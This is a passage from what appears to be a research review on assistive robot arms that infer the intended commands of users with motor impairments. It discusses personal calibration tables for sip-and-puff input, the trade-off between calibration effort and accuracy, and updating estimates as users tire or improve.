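Parts of this combination already exist. Bobu and colleagues compared each push with calibration data, but the data came from other people. Jain fitted β* to individual users, but for steering and without a test for missing features. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) may describe the system closest to a personal baseline. The system uses calibration tasks to learn whether a person tends to correct too much, too little, too early or too late, and then adjusts their feedback to compensate. This improved the feedback by 61% on the calibration tasks and by 55% on tasks the system had not trained on. However, the system does not test whether a particular correction points to a missing feature. Nobody appears to have built the full combination for a robot arm, or tested it on corrections from people with severe motor impairments.

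### The cost of calibration

The richer models are worthwhile only if the improvement in the robot's understanding outweighs the burden of calibration on the user. In the sip-and-puff example, where the user intends a soft sip 85% of the time, the robot identifies the intention correctly 73% of the time if it takes every command at face value, and 92% of the time if it chooses the most likely intention from the full table. The lapse model gives no improvement over 73%, because the most likely intention under it is always the one that matches the received command. With the full table, however, the robot would misread nearly every deliberate hard sip in this situation unless the user repeated it or the robot required more certainty before intervening.

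A rough calibration is usually enough to achieve this gain. With the other entries unchanged, the robot interprets a hard sip as a failed soft one whenever its estimate of how often soft sips register as hard is above about 6%. The true rate is 28%. Ten prompts for each type of breath give a 96% chance of seeing the error at least once, and one case in ten is enough to change the robot's interpretation. The full set of forty prompts, at up to five seconds each, takes less than three and a half minutes, not counting rests. Five prompts for each type of breath would halve the work, but the chance of seeing the error would fall to 81%.

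The personal baseline needs a separate set of pushes, which are more tiring than sips. The robot could start with a typical baseline for people who use the same device and adjust it as it collects data from the user. Estimating the choice set from the user's own motions and interpreting several corrections together require no calibration trials, although designers still have to choose settings for both. If a user can manage only a few minutes of practice, it makes sense to begin with those two methods and use the available trials for the errors that the device makes most often.

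These measurements can become outdated as the user tires or improves. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall planned to add fatigue and learning to their model. Everyday use could supply some of the missing data. If a user switches modes and immediately switches back, the first switch was probably a mistake, and the robot can update its table without asking the user for another sip.
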